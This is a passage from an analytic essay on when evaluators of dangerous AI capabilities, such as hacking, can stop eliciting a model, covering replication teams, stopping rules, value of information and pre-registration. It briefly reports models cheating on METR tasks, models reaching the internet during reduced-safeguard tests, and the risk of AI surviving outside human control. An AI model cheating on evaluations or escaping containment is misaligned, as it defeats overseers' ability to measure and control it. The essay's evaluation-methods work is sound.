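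Part of that gap could still be due to weak elicitation. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of science questions, which confirms that it was running the model correctly but doesn't test the scaffold used in its agentic tests, a standard ReAct loop. *DCAS* (2026) found that every fine-tuned coding model it studied did worse on at least one scaffold other than the one used in its training. DeepSeek V4 may also have done worse on CAISI's scaffold, though CAISI used the same one for all its models to keep the comparison fair.

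Outside evaluators' budgets also vary widely on the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* allows 2 million new tokens plus 20 million that the model has already processed and rereads. The units differ, so the budgets can't be compared exactly. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and lists the token budget among the likely reasons. Epoch AI's earlier scores were also too low. After it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher.

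Two teams can also get different scores for reasons unrelated to how hard they tried. The Decoder reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on the same science questions, depending on the settings. On agentic tests, Anthropic found that strict memory limits can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded, because its memory use briefly spikes. The second team should reproduce the original score with the original set-up, as Glazunov and Brand did, before treating a small gain as evidence of weak elicitation.

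### Comparing the teams task by task

Two teams can get the same total by solving different tasks. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's scaffold, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs together solved eight. Comparing only the totals would miss the two problems that the second run added.

In the five-scaffold comparison from *ReCreate* described earlier, GPT-4o solved 184 of 300 SWE-bench Lite issues with at least one scaffold, but only 147 with the best single scaffold. Each of the other four missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found more widely that scaffolds change which tasks a model solves, but that no one scaffold is better overall.

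The overlap between two teams also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team solves 30 tasks, another solves 28, and 24 of those are the same. The first team had already solved 24 of the other team's 28, or about 86%. If those 28 are a fair sample of all the tasks the model can solve, then the first team's 30 are also about 86% of the total, which gives

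N = (30 × 28) / 24 = 35.

Together, the teams solved 30 + 28 − 24 = 34 tasks, so the estimate is that only one task was missed by both teams. For GPT-5 Pro, the formula gives 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 problems, compared with the eight seen.

This estimate is nearly always too low for AI evaluations, because teams that share methods solve and miss the same tasks, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. In AI vs. Humans, every AI team failed the same challenge, according to Anthropic. Any two of the top four agents would therefore give an estimate of 19 × 19 / 19 = 19, which implies that they missed no solvable challenges. About 14% of the human teams solved the remaining challenge. This doesn't prove that an AI could have solved it, but the agents' shared failure wasn't evidence that an AI couldn't.

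The estimate can be far too low even if the teams work independently, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model can solve 52 tasks. Both teams always solve 20 easy ones, and each has a one-in-four chance of solving each of the 32 hard ones. Each team would then solve about 28 tasks, with about 22 in common, and the formula would give 36 instead of 52.

Applying the formula separately to easy and hard tasks gives a better estimate. In this example, each team solves eight of the hard tasks, with two in common, so the estimate for that group is 8 × 8 / 2 = 32, which is correct. But this estimate depends on an overlap of just two tasks. If the teams had by chance shared only one, it would be 64, and if they had shared three, it would be 21.

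Specialised teams cause the opposite error. If one team is good at cryptography and the other at websites, they will share few successes, and the estimate will be too high. An evaluator can reasonably treat low overlap as a warning that a lot remains unseen, but shouldn't conclude from high overlap that almost everything has been found.

### Designing the check

For the hacking test, an organiser outside both teams could run the check in about two weeks. The second team should get the same model version, without refusals, and the same token budget and development tasks. A team using the public product may spend its time working around refusals, and its failure would then be weak evidence about the first team's work. The second team should start without seeing the first team's scaffold, so that it doesn't copy the same assumptions. If time allows, it can then try to improve that scaffold.

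Both teams should give their finished scaffolds to the organiser, who runs them on tasks that neither team has seen. This takes little extra effort in a competition, where the challenges are new to everyone, but a benchmark's organisers have to hold some tasks back deliberately. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in its three easier tiers, while Epoch AI holds back the other 53. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. With only 53 problems held back, the gap would need to be about 15 points to be statistically significant, so a small reserve can detect only severe overfitting.

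Prizes should reward what the check is meant to find. Capture-the-flag events usually break ties by speed, which matters little for an elicitation check. In AI vs. Humans, Claude solved as many challenges as the winning AI team, but the Anthropic researcher who launched it started 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would otherwise have placed first among the AI teams. The organiser could instead pay for each task that no earlier team had solved, which would give teams a reason to try unusual methods.

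The amount of money also matters. At $150 an hour, CAI's 500 hours would cost $75,000, ten times Palisade's whole prize pool. The $7,500 pool, split evenly among the five outside teams, would have paid for about ten hours each at that rate. Palisade got far more work than it paid for because the entrants had other reasons to build agents. An evaluator with an obscure biology test can't count on that, and should probably pay a fixed fee for the work plus a bonus for improvements. The teams should also fill in the same effort record as the original evaluator, so that readers can tell a serious failed attempt from a brief one.

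Suppose the other team's scaffold solves 46 of the 100 tasks, including 38 of the original 42 and eight new ones. The four-point lead is weak evidence that its scaffold is better, because the teams' results differ on 12 tasks and the standard error of the difference is about √12, or 3.5 points. The eight new successes matter more. If they are legitimate, the model has now solved 50 tasks at least once, and the overlap formula estimates that it can solve about 51.

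Some of the eight newly solved tasks may be due to luck, since the model has had another attempt at every task. The organiser can check by running the original scaffold a second time. If it also solves four or five new tasks, the other team's method has added little. If it solves none, the first effort missed something. The developer should decide beforehand whether the 50% threshold refers to one scaffold's success rate or to all the tasks the teams solved, because here that choice determines whether the model needs extra safeguards.

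### Recruitment, secrecy and motives

Finding good teams is hard. Petrov and Volkov invited 14, and two accepted. None of the nine security start-ups they approached took part, although the organisers had expected them to welcome the publicity. Four other teams volunteered without being invited. If only hobbyists with a free weekend take part, their failure to beat a score means much less than a failure by experienced engineers. The organiser should therefore report who took part, as well as who won.

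Recruitment is even harder when the subject is dangerous. Hacking puzzles are fairly safe to hand out, but a developer can't give strangers a model without safeguards and ask them to design a pathogen. Even professional evaluators have accidents. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside hacking tests with reduced safeguards. In one case, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access to copy the conditions of a real attack, while in another, Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated.

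A developer can limit the check to a few vetted teams, give a wider group harmless tasks that need similar skills, or set up a separate team inside the company. All of these reduce the variety of methods, and elicitation may affect performance on harmless tasks differently than on dangerous ones. Government institutes are well suited to be vetted teams because they can handle secret material. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly after its release and before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Working together let them pool their skills, but a joint test doesn't check one team's elicitation against another's.

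Shared methods are likely to remain a problem even with good recruitment. Many teams read the same papers and start from the same few public scaffolds. Claude Code, for instance, was part of at least two of the four agents that solved 19 challenges in AI vs. Humans. Ten such teams may provide only as much of a check as two or three independent ones. An organiser can ask one team to avoid the popular scaffolds, or choose people from a different background, such as professional hackers who have never built an AI agent.

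A start-up with a product to sell will publish a win and may keep quiet about a loss, so published attempts to beat a score will look more successful than attempts in general. Anthropic's account of its competitions is more informative than most because it includes two events in which Claude solved nothing. Developers want high coding scores but may be content with low scores on dangerous tasks, so an outsider who fails to match a developer's coding score has probably elicited the model less well or closed a loophole that raised the developer's score. If an outsider easily beats the developer's score on a dangerous task, the developer probably stopped too soon.

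## Deciding to stop

After a second team has tried to elicit the model's hacking ability, the evaluator could always hire a third, so at some point they have to decide that another round isn't worth running. They can use one of five simple stopping rules, each of which supports a different claim about the model.

| Stop when | What the evaluator can then claim | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
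| A fixed budget runs out | Every model had the same allowance | The score may still be rising |
| The effort matches a named adversary's | Someone with those resources would probably do no better | The evaluator misjudged the adversary, or adversaries share what they find |
| The slope of the capability curve falls below a set value | A little more of the same effort would add little | The set-up flattened the curve, or a new method starts another rise |
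| A second team fails to improve the score | A team with those resources found no easy gain | The second team was weak or had the same blind spots |
| The score crosses the threshold | The developer has to act, whatever further effort would show | The model cheated or was lucky |

If the curve never flattens, the slope rule never applies, and the evaluator continues until the budget runs out. The adversary rule is safest when the evaluator elicits more capability than the adversary would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations could settle whether malicious actors can misuse a model if evaluators are consistently better than attackers at elicitation.

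The slope rule also needs to allow for noise. Only a gain of at least eight points would matter to the hacking evaluator. If the last round added one point with a standard error of 3, the 95% interval reaches about 7 points, and the evaluator can reasonably stop. With a standard error of 5, the interval reaches about 11 points, so the result is inconclusive. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, applies the opposite test, crediting an agent with an improvement only if the lower confidence bound on the gain is at least the smallest useful gain.

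Crossing the threshold is the best reason to stop early, but an evaluator who tries enough ineffective revisions will eventually cross it by luck. One confirming run on new tasks removes most of this risk. For example, a model with a true success rate of 42% would score at least 50 out of 100 only about 6% of the time.

### METR's exit condition

METR's 2024 guidelines base the decision on the model's failures instead of its score. The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best scaffold available. The evaluator then finds the most important causes of failure on the development tasks, deals with them and runs the tasks again. This continues until the evaluator has

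1. fixed or corrected for every spurious failure, the kind with an easy and general fix, and
2. either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the top five and found that new types keep appearing.

Suppose the hacking model fails 14 of 25 development tasks. Six runs hit a time limit and three wait for a human's approval. These nine failures are spurious, so the evaluator has to fix them. The other five come from confused reasoning about network permissions. The evaluator tries a better prompt and a note-taking tool, and the model then passes two of the five tasks. If nothing else important turns up, the evaluator may stop and move on to the test tasks, because METR asks only for a good-faith effort on real failures.

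METR doesn't explain why the second half of condition 2 treats new kinds of failure as a reason to stop, when they sound like a reason to continue. Presumably the reasoning is that if an agent keeps meeting new obstacles as it gets past old ones, no short list of fixes will get it to the end of the task.

An outside reviewer who checks the transcripts can accept a real failure if it never appeared on the development tasks, if the evaluator tried and failed to fix it on those tasks, or if it remained after the evaluator had addressed the five biggest causes of failure.

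An evaluator can still meet the condition half-heartedly. METR doesn't define a "major" type of failure or say how many days of work make a good-faith effort, and the number five is arbitrary. The condition is also the same for a harmless model and a potentially catastrophic one. It's most useful as a minimum. An evaluator who hasn't met it shouldn't stop unless the model has already crossed the threshold.

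### Minimum informative budgets

AISI plans to develop a "minimum informative budget", which evaluators could use to decide when to stop adding tokens. It would be based on when a model's reach (the set of tasks it can solve) stops growing. AISI also reports reach and reliability at each token budget, so readers can tell a weak model from one that was given too few tokens.

AISI hasn't published a procedure or any values, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the hacking model solves 44 tasks at least twice when each run has 5 million tokens, 49 with 10 million, 52 with 20 million and still 52 with 40 million. The minimum informative budget would then be about 20 million tokens. A test at 5 million would miss eight tasks that the model can solve repeatedly.

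Reach is a better signal than the average score here, because the average can keep rising as the model succeeds more often on tasks it could already do. That matters less to someone asking whether the model can do the tasks at all. But the evaluator has to pay for the 40-million-token runs to learn that 20 million would have been enough. This saves money only if 20 million is also enough for the next model, and newer models have tended to benefit from larger budgets.

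*Knowing When to Stop*, by AISI's Toby Pilditch (2026), describes a more developed rule, but for a narrower question. Its program, optstop, ends repeated sampling once the estimated success rate is precise enough. By default, it uses a 97% credible interval, a range with a 97% probability of containing the true rate given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. In the paper's tests, sampling stopped when this range was less than 5 percentage points wide. The program can also end sampling when the range stops narrowing. If the success rate is below 1%, it treats the range as five times wider than it is, because further sampling may still produce a rare success.

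In nine trials with about 2,000 planned attempts each, optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points. The trials used question-answering and writing tests, but no long agentic tasks. No success rate was low enough to trigger the extra caution, which Pilditch tested separately.

The hacking evaluator would save less, because repeating the same 100 tasks can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen. And optstop can't correct for a missing tool, so it makes sense to use it to save money on repeated attempts and spend that money on elicitation.

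### What another round is worth

These rules all leave out what depends on the answer. Decision theory includes it through the *value of information*, which is how much a test's result is expected to improve a decision. The idea goes back to *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by the engineer Ronald Howard (reprinted in Howard, 1983).

In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. It doesn't know its own costs, which lie between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which lies between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact costs before bidding would raise that profit by 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract.

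So a test that can't change the decision is worth nothing, however much we learn from it. If the developer will add safeguards at either 42% or 55%, the hacking evaluator can stop now. Howard also points out that no real experiment is worth more than the clairvoyant's price, since none can do better than remove the uncertainty completely.

METR's expenditure-adjusted score looks similar but serves a different purpose. It weighs an agent's score against the cost of running the agent. This identifies the best budget for someone who benefits from the agent's work, whereas an evaluator benefits only from a better decision about the model.

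### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 4% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Releasing such a model without safeguards would cause $20 million of harm. Safeguards cost $1 million and, to keep things simple, prevent all of the harm. The evaluator can run a round of elicitation for $0.1 million. The round has a 60% chance of revealing the capability if the model has it, and it never raises a false alarm.

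Without the round, the developer compares the $1 million cost of safeguards with an expected harm of 4% × $20 million = $0.80 million, and releases the model unguarded. With the round, there are two ways to lose money:

- The round finds the capability (4% × 60% = 2.4%) and the developer pays for safeguards: 2.4% × $1 million = $0.024 million.
- The round misses the capability (4% × 40% = 1.6%) and the harm happens: 1.6% × $20 million = $0.320 million.

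The round cuts the expected loss from $0.80 million to $0.344 million. This $0.456 million reduction is far more than the round's $0.1 million cost, so the evaluator should run it.

Suppose it finds nothing. The chance that the model is over the line is now

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.96) = 1.64%.

A second round would probably be less productive, because the evaluator has already tried the best ideas. If it costs the same but would find the capability only 30% of the time, its value is the chance of finding something multiplied by what the discovery would save:

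1.64% × 30% × ($20 million − $1 million) ≈ $0.093 million.

That is slightly less than the round costs, so the evaluator stops. Stopping does not mean the model is safe, since the expected harm from releasing it is still about $0.33 million. The developer accepts that harm because safeguards would cost more.

A perfect test at this point would be worth 1.64% × $19 million, or about $0.31 million. By Howard's argument, no further elicitation programme can be worth more than that.

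### How fragile the answer is

The second round falls short by only about $7,000, so small changes to a single input reverse the decision.

| Change to one input | Value of the second round | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.093 million | Stop |
| Second round detects 35%, not 30% | $0.109 million | Run it |
| First round would have detected 50%, not 60% | $0.116 million | Run it |
| Harm is $22 million, not $20 million | $0.103 million | Run it |
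| Starting chance is 5%, not 4% | $0.118 million | Run it |
| Starting chance is 3%, not 4% | $0.070 million | Stop |

When the benefit of a round roughly equals the effort it takes, running it and skipping it have nearly the same expected result, so the wrong choice does little harm. The main risk is larger errors in the inputs.

The detection rate is probably the hardest input to estimate. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a model of how tests miss capabilities. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, a model that is *g* units over the line escapes detection with probability

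exp(−r·g),

where *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. With r = 0.92, the tests catch 60% of models that are one unit over the line, but only 37% of those half a unit over. A single figure such as 60% therefore hides a lot of variation, and models just over the line are the easiest to miss. Bova and colleagues say that estimating these rates accurately will usually be difficult. A developer with good records could check how often a round of similar size revealed capabilities that later work confirmed in older models.

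A round isn't always worth more when the model is more likely to be dangerous, either. In this example, safeguards are worth their cost once the chance of a dangerous model exceeds 5%. If that chance starts at 12%, a developer who runs no tests should add them. The first round is worth nothing by itself, because the chance would still be 5.2% if it found nothing, and the decision would be the same. But if both rounds found nothing, the chance would fall to 3.7% and the developer could skip the safeguards. The two rounds together would save about $50,000 more than they cost, which an evaluator who considers only the next round would miss.

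The hacking evaluator forecast about a 27% chance of reaching 50%. A null result from the first round would lower that chance to about 13%, which is still too high to go without safeguards given these stakes, so the developer should stop testing and add them. A null result could justify omitting the safeguards only if the round would detect at least 86% of dangerous models. Stopping elicitation is a separate decision from clearing a model, and the best reason to stop here is that the model needs safeguards anyway.

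### Which method to try next

Evaluators also have to choose between methods, such as a new tool, another scaffold or fine-tuning. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved an idealised version of this problem. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains an unknown reward. She opens them one at a time and, when she stops, keeps the best reward she has found.

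Weitzman gave each box a *reservation price*. This is the size of a guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If there is no delay, the reservation price *z* of a box with cost *c* and reward *x* solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

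The rule can favour options that will probably fail. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and takes twice as long. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is worth much more on its own (55.5 against 19.7), but the company should try omega first, because it can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails.

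If a box contains either a reward *R*, with probability *p*, or nothing, its reservation price is

z = R − c/p.

In the worked example, finding the capability saves $19 million, and *p* is the chance that the model has the capability and the method reveals it. The costs and chances in the table are invented.

| Method | Cost | Chance of revealing the capability | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
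| Debugging tool | $20,000 | 0.8% | $16.5 million |
| Second scaffold | $30,000 | 0.3% | $9 million |
| Fine-tuning | $150,000 | 1.2% | $6.5 million |
| Team of agents | $100,000 | 0.4% | −$6 million |

The evaluator should start with the debugging tool. Fine-tuning is the most likely to work but comes third, because the first two options offer more chance of success per dollar. The team of agents isn't worth trying. The second round in the worked example fails the same test, since $0.1 million divided by its 0.49% chance of success is about $20.3 million, more than the $19 million a discovery would save.

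Several of Weitzman's assumptions fail for elicitation, most importantly independence. Every method's success depends on whether the model has the capability, so each failure makes the other methods less promising. If the debugging tool and the second scaffold both failed, the reservation price of fine-tuning would drop from $6.5 million to about $2.3 million, assuming that the methods succeed independently when the model has the capability. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated when rewards are related. He thought it plausible that a box which reveals something about the others should be opened earlier. Reading failed transcripts is an example, since it rarely raises the score by itself but shows which method to try. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) reviews later work, including proofs that even approximating the best fully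 adaptive strategy is hard.

The rule also fails under a deadline. If Weitzman's company had time for only one technology, it should choose alpha. An evaluator with three days left should likewise pick the method with the highest expected value on its own, rather than the long shot.

Teams often try several methods at once. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) studied searchers who open boxes in batches, and ruled out most simple rules for doing so. Weitzman also assumed that Pandora knows the odds for each box. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) drops that assumption for repeated answers from one model, where the searcher can learn the odds by sampling. An evaluator who tries fine-tuning once per model has far fewer results to learn from.

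Finally, Pandora keeps only one reward, whereas an evaluator can combine methods, such as a debugging tool and a better prompt. Weitzman expected his rule to be a rough planning guide when its assumptions fail, and that seems about right here. The rule is a good reason to try promising, low-effort methods first, but it is too rough to rank methods precisely.

### Guessed probabilities and catastrophic losses

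The 4% and the 60% are guesses, so one could object that the calculation only restates an opinion. Using ranges partly answers this objection. If the developer can say only that the starting chance is between 2% and 8%, the first round is worth at least $0.23 million across that range, so the evaluator should run it. The second round is worth between $0.05 million and $0.19 million, which is too wide a range to settle whether to run it. If the evaluator can't narrow the range, they have to decide on other grounds.

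Developers make these guesses even if they don't write them down. A developer who stops after one round and releases the model has acted as if a second round wasn't worth the effort. Writing the numbers down lets critics dispute a specific one.

In the worked example, greater harm can make a test less valuable, contrary to the objection that a potential catastrophe makes almost any test worth its price. If the harm is $200 million and safeguards cost $1 million, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%. A null result from the first round would leave that chance at 1.64%, so the developer would add safeguards anyway and the round is worth nothing. Only a test that detected at least 88% of dangerous models could change the decision. When safeguards are cheap compared with the harm, developers should add them instead of running more tests.

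The objection is much stronger when protection is expensive too. Suppose the harm is $10 billion and the only protection is to withhold the model, which costs $500 million. Both figures are 500 times larger than before, so every round is worth 500 times more. The second round would be worth about $47 million, so the evaluator should run it and probably many more.

Evaluators have limited staff, so in practice they need a budget ceiling. With a ceiling, they also have to compare models. A second round on this model is worth $93,000, while a first round on another model with the same stakes is worth $456,000, so the other model should come first. But reaching the ceiling doesn't show that a model is safe. If the money runs out while another round would still be worth its cost, the developer should use a larger safety margin or delay the release.

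### Rules registered before testing

Evaluators may also stop when the result suits them and justify the decision afterwards. Calculating the value of information doesn't prevent this, because the developer can choose the calculation's inputs after seeing the score.

Pre-registration makes this harder. Before testing, the evaluator puts the plan in a time-stamped record that nobody can quietly change. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a six-stage protocol in which evaluators register their goals, methods and analysis before collecting data. The record can be private, or open only to reviewers, which suits dangerous subjects. Evaluators may depart from the plan but must explain each departure in the final report. Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, whose incentives led them to bury evidence of side effects until regulators required them to register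 clinical trials.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the capability threshold during the design phase instead of debating it during the evaluation. The stopping rule should go in the same document. For the hacking evaluator, it might read:

- Stop if the model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks and repeats this on fresh ones. The developer then adds safeguards.
- Stop if the METR condition holds and two different kinds of change in a row solve no new development task. The report then calls the score a plateau for these methods.
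- Stop after two weeks or $30,000. The report then says that the budget ended the work and whether the score was still rising.

The second condition counts newly solved tasks because each of the 25 development tasks is worth four points, so a rule such as "stop when gains fall below two points" would be of little use.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* adds a safeguard against unreported restarts. Every audit that begins uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, even if nobody finishes it, so an evaluator who abandons an unwelcome run and starts again has less of that allowance left.

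*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) shows such discipline in practice. Its software would not start an experiment unless the registered plan exactly matched the saved version. One of the 15 planned runs failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded that if it failed, they would stop trying and report the result as missing. The attempt failed, and they followed the plan.

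A registered rule for elicitation can't be quite so strict, because evaluators learn what to try from the failures they see. An evaluator who discovers a broken tool on the last day should fix it, regardless of the plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) allows for such learning. It recommends that researchers disclose how many prompt versions they tried during development and decide in advance how to treat refusals. An evaluator can do the same by leaving the methods open and setting the stopping conditions in advance.

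### Why published evaluations stopped

When evaluators publish a reason for stopping, it is usually that they had reached a set budget or that performance had stopped improving. Kwa and colleagues gave their models enough tokens for the success rate to level off. AISI ended its runs on The Last Ones at a fixed token budget and reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at that point, so readers know the result is a lower bound.

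METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes closest to arguing from the value of information. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could pose a catastrophic risk within six months by automating AI research or by surviving on their own outside human control. Its most aggressive projection was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it considered even 20 hours too low for either danger. METR concluded that its checks on the scaffold, faulty tasks and cheating would not change the result.

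This is a good reason to stop, though the margin was thinner than the raw figures suggest. Counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised the projection to about 19 hours, assuming it rose in proportion to the measured horizon. Removing the faulty tasks as well might have raised it to about 24. That wouldn't have shown the model was dangerous, since METR put the danger level somewhere above 20 hours and had good reason not to count cheating as success. But after a few more corrections of this size, METR would have needed a new argument.

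METR's case also depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR didn't verify this, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report.

In a 1968 paper in Howard's collection, James Matheson complained that people usually decide how much analysis to do by intuition and budget, without asking what the analysis is worth. People still seem to decide this way in most AI evaluations.

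### A checklist for judging a report

Someone at a regulator who receives the hacking evaluator's report won't be able to repeat the work, but they can look in the report for answers to the questions in the table. The first three are the most urgent, because without those answers the reader has no basis for finding a low score reassuring.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What ended the work? | One named reason, such as a crossed threshold, a plateau, a deadline or lack of money |
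| Was the score still rising? | The gains from the last few revisions and the last doubling of tokens, with error bars |
| What result would have changed the decision? | A specific score, and the chance that more effort would reach it |
| When did the evaluator choose the stopping rule? | A time-stamped record from before the test; *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the public can verify the evaluation's design plan |
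| Did the evaluator depart from the plan? | A list of changes, with reasons |
| Whose effort was the evaluator matching? | A named actor with a budget, and an account of any shortfall |
| Why did the remaining runs fail? | An explanation for each, with no spurious failures left uncorrected |
| How many prompts and scaffolds did the evaluator try? | The full number, and a final score on fresh tasks |
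| How did the evaluator treat refusals and cheating? | Rules fixed in advance, and the score under other reasonable rules |
| Has anyone else tried to beat the score? | Who tried, for how long and with what access |
| How likely was the evaluation to find the capability? | A range, with evidence from earlier models or deliberately weakened ones |
| What did the evaluator take on trust? | The developer's assurances, and who could edit the report |
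| What happens if the budget ended the work? | A larger safety margin, safeguards or a date for another test |
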